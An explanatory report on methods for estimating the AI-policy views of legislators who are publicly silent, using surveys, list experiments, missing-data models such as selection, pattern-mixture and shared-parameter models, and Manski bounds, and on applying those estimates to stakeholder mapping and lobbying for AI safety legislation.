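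Private positions on AI occasionally leak. In June 2025, Axios (2025) saw a proposal that Marsha Blackburn had circulated privately with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium and exempt certain state laws. Her spokesperson said she did not plan to offer it as an amendment. The private document is a better guide to what she would have accepted than her later public amendment to strike the whole moratorium.

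The 99–1 vote nearly left no record of how each senator voted. According to Axios (2025), Cruz suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out together and no names are recorded, but she asked for a recorded vote. Cruz may have wanted to spare his colleagues from going on record, to avoid a lopsided defeat or to save time at four in the morning. If Blackburn had agreed, trackers would have had no individual votes by the other senators to misread.

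Leaks are a biased sample, because reporters hear most about members who are already active on AI. A member of the agriculture committee who has said nothing about it is much less likely to appear in a leak. Solender reported that Ted Lieu had privately pitched Democratic leaders on a bipartisan select committee on AI. But Lieu had already been publicly promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, so the private pitch mostly confirmed what an analyst would have guessed.

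Whip counts are more systematic. Before an important vote, each party's whips ask members how they intend to vote, so that leaders know whom to persuade. Nathan Canen, Chad Kendall and Francesco Trebbi, in *Unbundling Polarization* (2020), compared the whip counts of 1977 to 1986 with the roll calls that followed. Parties apply most of their pressure between the whip count and the roll call, so members who switch from no to yes show how much that pressure achieved. Canen and colleagues estimated that party discipline accounted for about 40 percent of the polarisation in voting over that period, and members' own differences for the rest.

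Nobody outside the leadership can check whether the same is true of AI, because parties keep current whip counts secret and the counts scholars use come from old archives. Members also don't always tell the whip how they plan to vote. A member who has already decided to vote yes may say "undecided" in the hope of getting something in return, and some members don't answer their own party's whips at all.

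### Candidate questionnaires

A questionnaire comes closer to the conditions of the economists' argument, because everybody knows that the candidate received the question and could have answered it. Since the 1990s the non-profit Vote Smart has sent candidates for Congress and state office a long policy questionnaire, and scholars have used the answers to separate what politicians want from what their parties make them do. In *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (2001), Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart used candidates' answers to predict their votes, then checked whether party membership still made a difference. It often did, especially on close and procedural votes.

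Participation has dropped sharply since then. Vote Smart has complained that parties and consultants tell candidates not to reply because an opponent can quote any answer in an advertisement. For candidates who refuse, its researchers have inferred likely answers from the public record, as AI trackers do. A database that includes both kinds of answers needs to mark which ones came from the candidates. Otherwise, an analyst who checks a tracker against it could be comparing one set of guesses with another.

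Which questions a candidate skips can help explain the silence. Suppose a questionnaire on twenty subjects goes to 100 candidates. Forty return it complete, 10 answer everything except the question about AI catastrophe, and 50 return nothing. The 50 probably refuse questionnaires as a general policy, so their silence reveals very little about their views on AI. The 10 were willing to commit themselves on abortion and taxes, so either they had no opinion about AI or they thought an answer was unusually risky. A "no opinion yet" box would separate some of the undecided from the cautious, although a cautious candidate could also tick it to hide a view.

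Questionnaires from interest groups are harder to use because the candidate knows which answer the sender wants. The same candidate may sound worried to a safety group and relaxed to an industry super PAC in the same week. If researchers could collect both answers, comparing them would show how much the candidate adjusts to the audience.

### A survey of state legislators

Researchers can also promise not to publish individual answers. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 American state legislators to ask them to complete an online survey about AI. They received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of just under 2 percent, which they describe as typical for this kind of survey. The replies came from legislative offices, so aides may have filled in some of the forms, much as press staff did when NOTUS asked members of Congress about their labels.

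Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to broad questions. 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, when the alternative was that they would not be too difficult to address. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. 96 percent supported the "careful management" of AI, but that question barely separates respondents' views because hardly anyone would oppose careful management.

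Democrats' and Republicans' answers diverged once the questions became specific. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, as did 18 percent of the Republicans. For autonomous weapons, 65 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought so.

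With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey can detect gaps of that size but not small ones. The 6-point difference on ethical risks has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so Republicans could be more worried than Democrats, or Democrats could be more worried by 20 points. It is reasonable to guess that the parties agree on this point, but the data don't establish it.

Jacobson and colleagues also examined votes on AI bills in three states, which show that a broad answer given in private reveals little about behaviour. In 2021, Colorado legislators split strictly along party lines over a bill on insurers' use of AI, after a debate about racial discrimination. A year later, some of the loudest opponents of that bill voted for limits on facial recognition in schools and policing. In Illinois, a 2019 law on notifying job applicants when AI reviews their interviews passed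 easily with bipartisan support, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made companies report applicants' race. All of these legislators, however they voted, could honestly have told a researcher that AI's ethical risks were a major concern.

The researchers suspect that even the agreement on mild rules was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted a weak law as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted it to prevent a stronger one. Both motives lead to the same vote on the bill, but private interviews about what each side expected to happen next could have told them apart.

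The survey is weak evidence at best of legislators' views on AI catastrophe. Its questions were about social and ethical risks, jobs, policing and weapons, and the legislators answered them almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Since then, some have left office and the rest have heard a great deal about AI.

### Asking indirectly

A legislator may not trust a promise of confidentiality, since a leaked answer could end a career. List experiments deal with this by hiding each person's answer to the sensitive question. The researcher gives a random half of the participants a list of four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a holiday". The other half gets the same four plus "AI could cause human extinction". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means about 40 percent hold the extra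 belief.

The protection disappears for anyone who agrees with all five statements or none, so the harmless ones need to include some that most people agree with and some that few do. The larger problem is that legislatures are too small for precise estimates. If the 129 state legislators had answered a list experiment instead, and their counts had a standard deviation of 1, the 40 percent estimate would have had a margin of error of about 35 points. Even if all 535 voting members of Congress took part, the margin would be about 17 points. The result would also describe only the group, so it couldn't show where any individual on a stakeholder map stands.

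That imprecision is often a bigger problem than the bias the method is meant to remove. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor, in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), reviewed thirty years of list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions was usually below 10 percentage points. Those studies mostly involved ordinary citizens, and politicians have more to lose. But a researcher surveying a few dozen legislators would usually do better to ask a direct question, promise confidentiality and accept some dishonesty.

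### When silent people don't answer surveys either

Private methods help only with people who take part. A legislator who avoids talking about AI in public, out of caution or lack of interest, is also likely to delete a university email that has AI in the subject line. Surveys may therefore collect more answers from people who already speak publicly, and few from those whose views are missing from the public record.

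In the survey of state legislators, about 94 of the 129 respondents, or 73 percent, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Even if only half of all state legislators thought so, the survey would have received the same 94 and 35 replies if 2.6 percent of the concerned legislators and 1 percent of the rest had responded. The researchers could not have observed that difference in response rates. The usual margin of error, about 8 points here, covers only random sampling error and does not account for such a difference.

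Jacobson and colleagues found that their sample was similar to the full population of state legislators in sex, length of service and chamber. But Democrats made up only 33 percent of the sample, compared with 45 percent of all legislators. An analyst can correct for party by giving each Democrat's answers more weight. This changes almost nothing on ethical risks, because the parties answered alike, but it raises support for formal regulation from about 48 to 51 percent. Weighting doesn't show whether the Democrats who replied are like those who didn't, and it can't make up for the lack of replies from six states, including California and Texas, which have both since passed major AI laws.

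Promising more privacy won't reduce non-response if people refuse before the first question, and emailing more legislators would mainly bring in more volunteers. A researcher with a limited budget would learn more by choosing 100 non-respondents at random and pursuing them by telephone, through former colleagues or in person until most had answered. If they were much more or much less worried than the 129 original respondents, that would be some of the first direct evidence about what their silence had meant.

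## Statistical methods for positions that are missing

Anyone who publishes a map of where members of Congress stand on AI risk has to decide how to handle the members who have said nothing. Every option, including leaving them off, assumes something about what they think, and that assumption is rarely explicit in published maps.

### What common practice assumes

Many analysts drop silent people. The charts in *What Washington Says About AGI*, for example, leave out the 151 members without substantial quotes on AI. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, similarly ignores missed votes in its scorecard of Congress, which rates members by how often the votes they cast agreed with the group's position. It scored seven Senate bills in 2025. A senator who agreed on three and missed the other four would get 100 percent, while one who voted on all seven and disagreed once would get 86 percent.

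Other analysts give silent people a neutral score or their party's average. Some ideal-point models use the party average automatically. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (Luque and Sosa, 2022) describes a model of Brazilian deputies in which each deputy's position comes from a bell curve centred on the party's average. The model would therefore place a deputy who never voted exactly at that average.

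To compare these practices, imagine two parties of 100 members each. In party A, 40 members are concerned about an AI catastrophe, but admitting this would hurt them, so only a quarter of them speak, compared with two thirds of the unconcerned. In party B, 80 members are concerned, and three quarters of each group speak. The analyst hears from 10 concerned and 40 unconcerned members of party A, and from 60 concerned and 15 unconcerned members of party B.

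| Treatment of silent members | Party A concerned | Party B concerned | Gap | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 60% |
| Drop them | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 56% |
| Score them as neutral (50) | 35% | 72.5% | 37.5 points | 54% |
| Give them their party's average | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 50% |

Dropping silent members overstates the gap between the parties by half. Giving them neutral scores gets the gap nearly right, but only because it puts both parties too low by similar amounts. It also makes the figure for party B wrong, even though that party's speakers were a fair sample. Giving silent members their party's average repeats the error in party A and makes the overall figure worse, because it gives more weight to party A's unrepresentative speakers.

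Filling in averages also creates false precision. With 50 speakers from party A, the usual formula gives a standard error of 5.7 points. If the analyst adds 50 copies of the party average and recalculates, the standard error falls to 2.8, even though the copies add no information. Multiple imputation fixes this by filling each gap with a random plausible value, repeating the process several times and counting the differences between the versions as uncertainty. But the plausible values normally come from the pattern among speakers, so the estimate for party A would still be about 20 percent.

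Ideal-point software usually reports more uncertainty for people with less data. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) confirmed this with simulated votes by 395 legislators on 1,455 bills. Among legislators with similar positions, those with more missing votes had larger standard errors. A larger standard error shows that the evidence is thin, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the missing votes would have differed from the recorded ones.

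### When an analyst can ignore the gaps

Let Y be a member's position, X everything the analyst can observe about the member, such as party and committee, and R whether the member has a record. The probability of any combination of position and record can be split into two parts:

P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | X) × P(R | Y, X)

The analyst wants to know P(Y | X), which is how common each position is among members of a given type. Donald Rubin showed in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when it is safe to estimate this without modelling who speaks. The main condition is that positions are missing at random, so that a member's position makes no difference to speaking once X is known:

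P(R | Y, X) = P(R | X)

The numbers that govern speaking must also be separate from those that govern positions, so that knowing one set reveals nothing about the other.

Filling in missing positions with party averages assumes that, within each party, whether members speak doesn't depend on their position. This assumption fails in Party A, where 1/4 of concerned members speak, compared with 2/3 of unconcerned members. Also accounting for committee, district and seniority may make the assumption more plausible but can't confirm it.

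If the condition fails, the analyst has to model who stays silent as well as what positions people hold. Statisticians have three main families of models for this, and each relies on an assumption that the analyst cannot test with the observed data.

### Selection models

Selection models describe what members think and then how their views affect whether they speak. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). Applied to AI, it has two equations:

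concern = a + bX + e

willingness to speak = c + dX + fZ + u

A member speaks if their willingness is above zero. The terms e and u cover everything the analyst can't observe, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is negative, members who are more worried than they look on paper are also less willing to speak. When both terms follow bell curves and e has spread σ, the average concern among speakers is

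a + bX + ρσλ

where λ depends on how many members speak. It is 1.40 when a fifth of them speak, 0.80 when half do and 0 when everyone does.

Suppose members of one type have an average concern of 5 out of 10, with σ = 2 and ρ = −0.5. The speakers average 3.6 if a fifth of the members speak and 4.2 if half do. An analyst who saw both figures could work out that the average would be 5 if everyone spoke.

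To find both figures, the analyst needs a variable, Z, that changes how likely members are to speak without changing what they think. A seat on a technology committee is unsuitable because members who care about AI may seek one out. Alphabetical order is more promising for roll calls, because senators near either end of the alphabet abstain more often than those in the middle, and a surname is unlikely to affect anyone's views on AI.

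Researchers can also create a Z by random assignment. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* explains that this makes it much easier to argue that Z has no direct effect on opinions. For example, researchers might send every silent office one email, then follow up with telephone calls to a randomly chosen half. The method also assumes that the calls work equally well on worried and unworried members.

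Bailey (2024), in *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys*, used randomized treatments of this kind to look for bias in a 2019 survey. The results suggested that nonresponse had lowered measured support for Donald Trump among Democrats and raised it among Republicans. If so, the survey results exaggerate the gap between the parties, just as dropping silent members does in the table.

Without a good Z, a selection model depends entirely on the assumed bell curves. The analyst then estimates silent members' views from the assumed shape of a distribution that is only partly visible.

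### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model splits the same probability the other way round:

P(Y, R | X) = P(R | X) × P(Y | R, X)

It treats speakers and silent members as two groups and combines them:

overall average = share who speak × speakers' average + share who are silent × silent members' average

The record supplies everything except the silent members' average. Roderick Little set out this approach in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data* (1993). One common way to fill the gap is to assume that

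silent members' average = speakers' average + Δ

where the analyst chooses Δ. Setting it to 0 gives the missing-at-random answer. In party A, concern is 20 percent among the 50 speakers and 60 percent among the 50 silent members, so the correct Δ is 40 points.

The public record does not reveal Δ, but people can at least discuss it. A lobbyist who has met dozens of silent offices may have a sensible view on whether they are more worried than offices that have spoken publicly, but is unlikely to have one on the correlation between two error terms.

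### Shared-parameter models

A shared-parameter model assumes that one hidden trait affects both what people think and whether they speak. If b is the trait, then for people with the same b and the same X, position and silence are unrelated:

P(Y, R | X, b) = P(Y | X, b) × P(R | X, b)

The analyst then averages over the values that b might take. For AI, b could be general caution, since cautious politicians may both worry more about new technology and say less in public. Politicians' silence on guns, abortion and taxes would help measure it.

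The method assumes that the trait explains the whole connection between views and silence, and this can't be tested. The assumption would fail for a member who speaks freely about everything else but hides a fear of AI to keep one donor happy.

### A joint model of voting and not voting

Political scientists have applied these ideas mainly to missing votes. In *No News Is News*, Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015) point out that standard roll-call methods assume the gaps are ignorable, even though legislators in many countries miss a large share of votes, often for political reasons.

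Their explanation involves competing principals, people or organisations that can each reward or punish a legislator. A party leader might want a yes vote while the governor of the legislator's province wants a no. Members of the European Parliament can face the same conflict between their national party and their European group. Missing the vote lets a legislator avoid openly defying either side.

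Suppose a deputy's ideal point is 0 and every bill is like the sharp vote in the earlier roll-call example, with β = 1.5 and α = 0. The deputy favours half of the bills. The party always wants a yes vote, so the deputy votes on every bill they favour but skips four out of five they oppose. After 100 bills, the record contains 50 yes votes, 10 no votes and 40 absences. A standard model uses only the recorded votes, 83 percent of which are yes, and places the deputy at +0.64.

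Rosas and colleagues instead jointly model how a legislator would vote and whether the legislator casts a recorded vote. If the analyst has correctly described the pressure to avoid voting no, the absences count as evidence of opposition and the deputy's estimate moves back towards 0.

Rosas and Shomer (2008), in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics*, had already built a simpler version, which Luque and Sosa set out in full. In the notation used earlier, it is

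P(yes) = Φ(βx − α + γc)

P(no recorded vote) = Φ(η + δc)

c is a legislator's general tendency not to vote, η reflects how many people skip the bill, and δ measures how sharply the bill separates habitual absentees from everyone else. γ links the two equations. If γ is negative, habitual absentees are more likely to oppose the bill than expected from their ideal points alone. If it is zero, absences provide no information about how anyone would have voted. This is a shared-parameter model because c appears in both equations.

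Rosas and Shomer applied it to two assemblies, including Argentina's lower house from 1993 to 1995, where 32 percent of the votes of 256 deputies on 64 roll calls were missing. They assumed that deputies from the same party and province had similar tendencies to abstain, because provincial party delegations influence deputies' behavior. The model identified the bills with the most abstention and those that best separated the deputies. About 20 parties held seats, but the results were informative only for the majority and opposition parties. Luque and Sosa consider 64 roll calls too few for general conclusions.

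Rosas and colleagues (2015) tested methods on simulated votes, where researchers know every legislator's true position and can measure each method's error, and on real votes, where they can see only how the estimates change. They conclude that modelling the suspected reasons for absence can improve inferences considerably over methods that assume absences are random.

Rosas and colleagues also warn that analysts can't use goodness of fit to choose between these models. The deputy in the example might favour half of the bills and hide four fifths of their opposition, or favour 83 percent of the bills and miss 40 percent of all votes because of illness and travel. In either case we would expect 50 yes votes, 10 no votes and 40 absences. Both explanations therefore fit the record perfectly, but the first places the deputy at 0 and the second at +0.64. For this reason, Rosas and colleagues say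 that the decision to model absences should rest on theory about the particular legislature.

Researchers code a missing vote differently depending on why they think the legislator missed it. Rodríguez and Moser (2015), in *Measuring and accounting for strategic abstentions in the US Senate, 1989–2012*, treat it as a middle category between yes and no. That suits a senator who skips votes out of indifference but misplaces one who is hiding strong opposition. In Argentina, where staying away is a common way to defy the party, some researchers have counted absences as no votes.

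*Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) covers 159,186 votes by 139 senators from 2009 to 2014. A method that treated missing votes as nonignorable had an error of 0.342 on one measure, compared with 0.348 to 0.355 for the other methods. The improvement is small but consistent, but it can't confirm predictions about votes that senators never cast, because there are no recorded votes to compare them with.

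Analysts can now fit such models with free software like *idealstan*, which was designed to handle legislators' strategic absences. *Generalized Ideal Point Models for Robust Measurement with Dirty Data* applied the software to a survey of voters and candidates in Japan and found that allowing for nonignorable missing answers can significantly change respondents' estimated positions.

Useful roll calls on AI are scarce, so an analyst could apply the model to topics instead of votes, coding each member as for, against or silent on twenty issues such as guns, cryptocurrency and AI. The number c would then measure a general tendency to stay silent.

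### Ordinary reasons for missing a vote

Before treating an absence as strategic, an analyst should find out how often legislators miss votes for routine reasons. *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* (Fortunato and Provins 2017) reports that in 1999 and 2000, members of the Alabama House took no position on over 24 percent of roll calls, while members of Wisconsin's lower house missed less than 1 percent. A missing vote therefore means something quite different in the two states.

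Fortunato and Provins argue that voting depends on whether legislators are willing and able to be in the chamber and to work out the best position to take. They tested this on more than seven million opportunities to vote in 99 state chambers. Legislators missed fewer votes where sessions were longer. Pay made no detectable difference, although poorly paid legislators might be expected to skip votes to do other jobs. Legislators with more resources for gathering information missed more votes, which is surprising if absence mostly reflects ignorance. They may be better at spotting votes worth avoiding.

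Typical rates are lower than Alabama's. Brown and Goodliffe (2017) report that state legislators missed an average of 5 percent of floor votes in 2011, though the worst tenth missed more than 14 percent. *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) puts the US Senate average at 5 to 10 percent. When the Senate passed its energy and data-centre package by 62 to 33 in November 2026, five of 100 votes were missing. That is about normal, so it gives no reason to suspect that senators were avoiding the issue.

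### What the NOTUS figures establish without assumptions

An analyst who doesn't trust any model of the missing positions can calculate bounds, an approach the economist Charles Manski has developed since the late 1980s. The analyst works out the answer twice, first as if every silent person held one view and then as if they all held the other. If the recorded positions are right, the truth must lie between the two results.

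The party breakdown in NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* makes this possible. It lists 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, or 255 members, although the article gives the total as 256. One missing member would change a party's percentage by less than half a point.

Calculating the bounds also requires the number of members in each party. On June 9, 2026, the House had 217 Republicans, 212 Democrats, one independent and five vacancies, according to the Clerk of the House's *Find Your Representative* page. The Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents. The two chambers together had 270 Republicans and 257 Democrats, so NOTUS had no label for 152 Republicans and 123 Democrats.

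NOTUS classed nearly 70 percent of the 118 Republicans, or about 82 people, as positive about AI. If none of the other 152 were positive, the share of all Republicans would be 82/270, or 30 percent. If all of them were, it would be 234/270, or 87 percent.

For Democrats, less than 15 percent of 134 means at most 20 people. If exactly 20 were positive, the positive share of all Democrats would be between 8 percent (20/257) and 56 percent (143/257).

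The two ranges overlap. Republicans could be anywhere from 79 points more positive than Democrats to 25 points less positive. NOTUS found a large party gap among the members it could classify, but its figures don't establish which party in Congress is more positive about AI without some assumption about the rest.

The relabelling that followed NOTUS's emails moved Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Neither label counts as positive, so these bounds don't change, but the lower bound on the share of Democrats who are critical falls from about 36 percent to 31 percent.

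Bounds are harder to calculate for catastrophic risk. Amram counted 42 senators who have made statements taking it seriously. If those statements are sincere, at least 42 percent of senators are concerned. The count alone doesn't give an upper bound, because it doesn't separate senators who have dismissed the danger from those who have never mentioned it. Tracker publishers could solve this by giving three counts for each question: yes, no and no record. A member who has discussed AI only in terms of data centres should count as having no record on catastrophe.

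### Narrowing the range with group evidence or a mild assumption

Evidence about a group can narrow the bounds even if it names no individual members. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and announced that a super-majority had voted to oppose adding a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a caucus has 90 members, that at least 60 voted against a proposal, and that only 30 have a public position on it. Even if all 30 oppose it, at least 30 of the 60 silent members must also oppose it. The lower bound on the share of silent members who oppose the proposal therefore rises from zero to half. This bound applies only to the exact question the group voted on, because a member who opposes a ban in the defence bill might accept one elsewhere.

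A mild assumption can also narrow the range of possible party gaps. Suppose an analyst assumes only that silent Republicans are at least as likely to be positive about AI as silent Democrats are. The gap is then smallest when nobody in either silent group is positive. In that case, 30 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats would be positive, putting Republicans ahead by about 23 points. The range for the gap shrinks from between −25 and +79 points to between +23 and +79.

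That assumption determines the direction of the gap, but its size remains very uncertain. The assumption could also be wrong. If fear of the president keeps worried Republicans quiet while fear of activists keeps enthusiastic Democrats quiet, the silent members of the two parties could be much more alike than the speakers, or the gap between them could even be reversed.

### Finding where a conclusion flips

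A sensitivity analysis measures how strong such an effect would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst first assumes that silent members resemble the speakers in their party, then makes silent Republicans steadily less positive and silent Democrats steadily more positive. This is a pattern-mixture model with a different Δ for each party. The table uses the NOTUS figures, rounded to whole numbers.

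| Shift in each party | Silent Republicans who are positive | Silent Democrats who are positive | Republican lead among all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 69% | 15% | 55 points |
| 10 points | 59% | 25% | 44 points |
| 25 points | 44% | 40% | 29 points |
| 50 points | 19% | 65% | 2 points |
| 60 points | 9% | 75% | −8 points |

The Republican lead disappears at a shift of about 52 points. Only 17 percent of silent Republicans would then be positive about AI, compared with 67 percent of silent Democrats, so each party's silent members would have almost the same views as the other party's vocal members. A reader who finds this far-fetched can reasonably accept that Republicans in Congress were more positive about AI in June 2026, even though the bounds alone don't prove it.

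A much smaller shift would overturn a stronger claim. If a campaigner said that the parties were at least 30 points apart, a shift of only 24 points would make the claim false. Strategic silence could plausibly cause a shift that large.

The two parties don't have to shift by the same amount. If no silent Republicans are positive, Democrats overtake Republicans once more than 47 percent of silent Democrats are positive. If at least 45 percent of silent Republicans are positive, Republicans stay ahead whatever silent Democrats think. Evidence about silent Republicans would therefore be a sensible priority for anyone still unsure which party is more positive.

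### Following up a random sample of silent members

A modest amount of new information can do more than a sophisticated model. Suppose researchers choose 40 of the 152 silent Republicans at random, pursue all of them until they answer, and find that 16 are positive about AI. The estimate for all Republicans is then

(82 + 0.4 × 152) / 270 = 53 percent

with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Without the follow-up, the range was from 30 to 87 percent.

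The researchers would probably not reach everyone. If 10 of the 40 refused and 12 of the other 30 were positive, the positive share of the sample could be anywhere from 12/40 to 22/40. The estimate for all Republicans would then run from 47 to 61 percent, plus sampling error at each end, which is still a large improvement.

The number of attempts needed to get an answer is also useful evidence. Suppose researchers email 200 silent legislators, of whom 100 are concerned about catastrophe, although the researchers don't know this. The first email brings replies from 20 concerned and 40 unconcerned legislators, and a second brings replies from another 16 and 24. If the same fraction of each group's remaining members reply each time, the fall from 20 to 16 implies a reply rate of one fifth among concerned legislators, and therefore a total of 100. The fall from 40 to 24 implies a rate of two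 fifths among unconcerned legislators, and also a total of 100. The researchers would correctly estimate that 50 percent of the legislators are concerned, although only 36 percent of those who replied are.

*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version of this idea. Overall willingness to reply may change between the first two attempts, but the effect of the missing answer on willingness must stay the same. The paper applies this method to a follow-up survey about the 2020 US election. People who don't vote are also less likely to answer surveys, and the paper found strong evidence that nonresponse was nonignorable. Its turnout estimates came close to official figures.

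That is an unusually good test because the results can be checked against official turnout figures. Researchers who used the method on legislators' AI views would have no equivalent check, and news could easily break the assumption. For example, if the president mocked fears of AI between the first email and the second, worried Republicans might become harder to reach while others did not.

### Updating the record after an event that makes people speak

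Surveys that question the same people repeatedly lose some of them over time. *Accounting for Nonignorable Unit Nonresponse and Attrition in Panel Studies* (Schifeling, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) shows how a refreshment sample can help. This is a new random sample, taken during a later round, which provides information about bias that the original participants alone cannot.

Researchers cannot sample additional members of Congress, but events sometimes push silent members into taking a position. After the 2026 midterms, Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Candidates who had avoided the subject would have found it harder to stay silent when opponents and reporters were raising it. A close roll-call vote on a clear AI question would reveal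 even more.

An analyst who wants to use such an event should publish predictions for the silent members beforehand and leave them unchanged. Suppose the prediction is an average concern of 40 out of 100, and the members who then break their silence average 65. The event itself may have caused some of that 25-point difference. If members with an earlier record rose from 40 to 55 over the same weeks, 15 points is the best available guess for the event's effect on everyone. The remaining 10 points suggest that the newly vocal members were already more worried than predicted before the event. This assumes that the event affected both groups equally, which may be wrong if it made hidden worries safer to express.

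The bounds still have to allow for members who stay silent after an event, but there are fewer of them. If 100 of the 152 unclassified Republicans took a clear position after an event, the range for the whole party would narrow from 56 percentage points to 19.

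## Using the estimates to plan advocacy

A campaign for AI safety rules might have enough staff to work closely with thirty of the more than five hundred congressional offices. Campaigners often use a stakeholder map to choose which thirty, so they can lose an ally or a vote if they misjudge someone's position.

### How stakeholder maps work

The usual way to map stakeholders is on a grid of power against interest, where interest means having a stake in the outcome. John Bryson's *What to do when stakeholders matter* (2004), a guide for public managers, describes the four groups on this grid. Players have both power and interest, and the crowd has little of either. Context setters have power but little direct interest, like a party leader who controls the floor schedule and rarely thinks about AI. Subjects have an interest but little power, like workers whom AI may replace.

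To make the grid, a planning team writes each name on a sticky label and moves the labels around until everyone agrees on where they go. But if the whole team has read the same tracker, they may all be repeating its mistakes.

Bryson describes a second grid for showing which side people are on, since the first one doesn't show this. It plots support and opposition against power, with a new grid for each proposal. A single grid for "AI regulation" would be misleading. For example, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants strong federal standards with independent testing, but opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. She could strongly support one safety bill and strongly oppose another.

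A campaign might then mobilise powerful supporters, try to persuade powerful people who are undecided, keep less powerful supporters informed and leave firm opponents alone. Bryson's version of this step has five levels of involvement, from informing people to letting them decide, and the campaign makes a different promise at each level. If it "consults" an office, for instance, it should later tell the office how its comments affected the plan.

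Both grids tend to work poorly for members who have said nothing about AI. Analysts usually judge interest from the same public record as position, so these members get a low interest score as well as a guessed position. That puts them in the crowd, and nobody calls them to check the guess.

The evidence that mapping stakeholders improves results is thin. Bryson cites Paul Nutt's study of 400 strategic decisions, which suggests that neglecting stakeholders' interests can easily lead to disaster. But Bryson concedes that critics could fairly say there is no overwhelming evidence that the maps themselves help.

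### Helping allies or courting the undecided

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that the main purpose of lobbying is to help these allies do more, rather than to change minds. Influencing a bill takes work, and legislators have too little time and staff for all the issues they care about. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, draft amendments and count votes.

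A lobbyist's help is worth most when it goes to the keenest allies. Suppose two members support safety tests for AI, and each has 40 hours of staff time a week. One office spends 4 hours on AI and the other spends 20. A lobbyist gives each a finished speech that saves 10 hours. In the simplest version of the model, each office divides the saved time among issues in the same proportions as the rest of its time, so the first spends one more hour on AI and the second spends five. A lobbyist can keep more of the saved time on AI by offering help that the office can use only by working on AI, such as developing an amendment with its staff.

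Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to favour productive allies, such as committee leaders, and to avoid opponents. Groups without money for campaigns can still get access because their research is useful, which is encouraging for a small AI safety charity.

They think lobbying undecided members directly makes sense when the member's preference is weak, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. Few AI bills have been likely to reach a public vote with the result in doubt. When one is, a campaign can also reach undecided members through its allies. Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, shows that this is attractive when access to legislators is costly, because a group can give its allies information that helps them persuade less sympathetic colleagues.

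In the model in *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (Awad 2020), however, an ally's endorsement persuades colleagues only if the ally is moderate enough to be credible. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, so an undecided Republican would learn very little about a milder AI bill from his support for it. They would probably learn more from the support of Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad 2025) adds that members with little formal power can be valuable if they influence those who have it. A grid that measures power by job title would miss these members.

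Helping allies and courting the undecided are vulnerable to different errors in the estimates. A campaign that helps allies can rank its opponents in entirely the wrong order without harm, but it needs to know which supporters will do the work. Position scores predict this poorly. Hall and Deardorff give the example of a legislator who is a committed environmentalist but does almost nothing on an environmental issue because they are new and sit on no relevant committee. The worst mistake is to treat someone as an ally who isn't one, because that person may waste the help or pass the campaign's private vote count to the other side.

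A campaign to persuade undecided members needs accurate estimates near the middle of the scale. Scoring silent members as neutral can place members with firm views there, and so can word-count scores that bunch together. The campaign could then spend weeks on members who have already made up their minds.

### One committee vote and two mistakes

Suppose a House committee of 25 is about to vote on a bill that requires safety tests for advanced AI. Twelve members have promised to vote yes and eleven to vote no. The other two, Ames and Boyd, have said nothing. The campaign's map assigns each of them the usual position of their party, which makes Ames an ally and Boyd an opponent. The campaign counts 13 votes, enough to win, so it spends $15,000 on amendments for Ames to propose and ignores Boyd.

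Both labels are wrong. Ames dislikes the bill and has a 20 percent chance of voting yes. Boyd is undecided and has a 30 percent chance. A thorough briefing costs $10,000 per office and would raise the chance to 40 percent for Ames and 70 percent for Boyd. The bill passes if either of them votes yes, and we can assume they decide independently.

| Offices briefed | Chance that the bill passes | Cost of briefing |
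|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | $0 |
| Ames | 58% | $10,000 |
| Boyd | 76% | $10,000 |
| Both | 82% | $20,000 |

If passing the bill is worth $500,000 to the campaign, briefing Boyd would bring a benefit of $160,000 for $10,000, so filing Boyd as an opponent costs the campaign $150,000. Filing Ames as an ally wastes the $15,000 and, worse, makes the campaign think it has already won. Had it known it was one vote short, it would probably have called Boyd despite the label.

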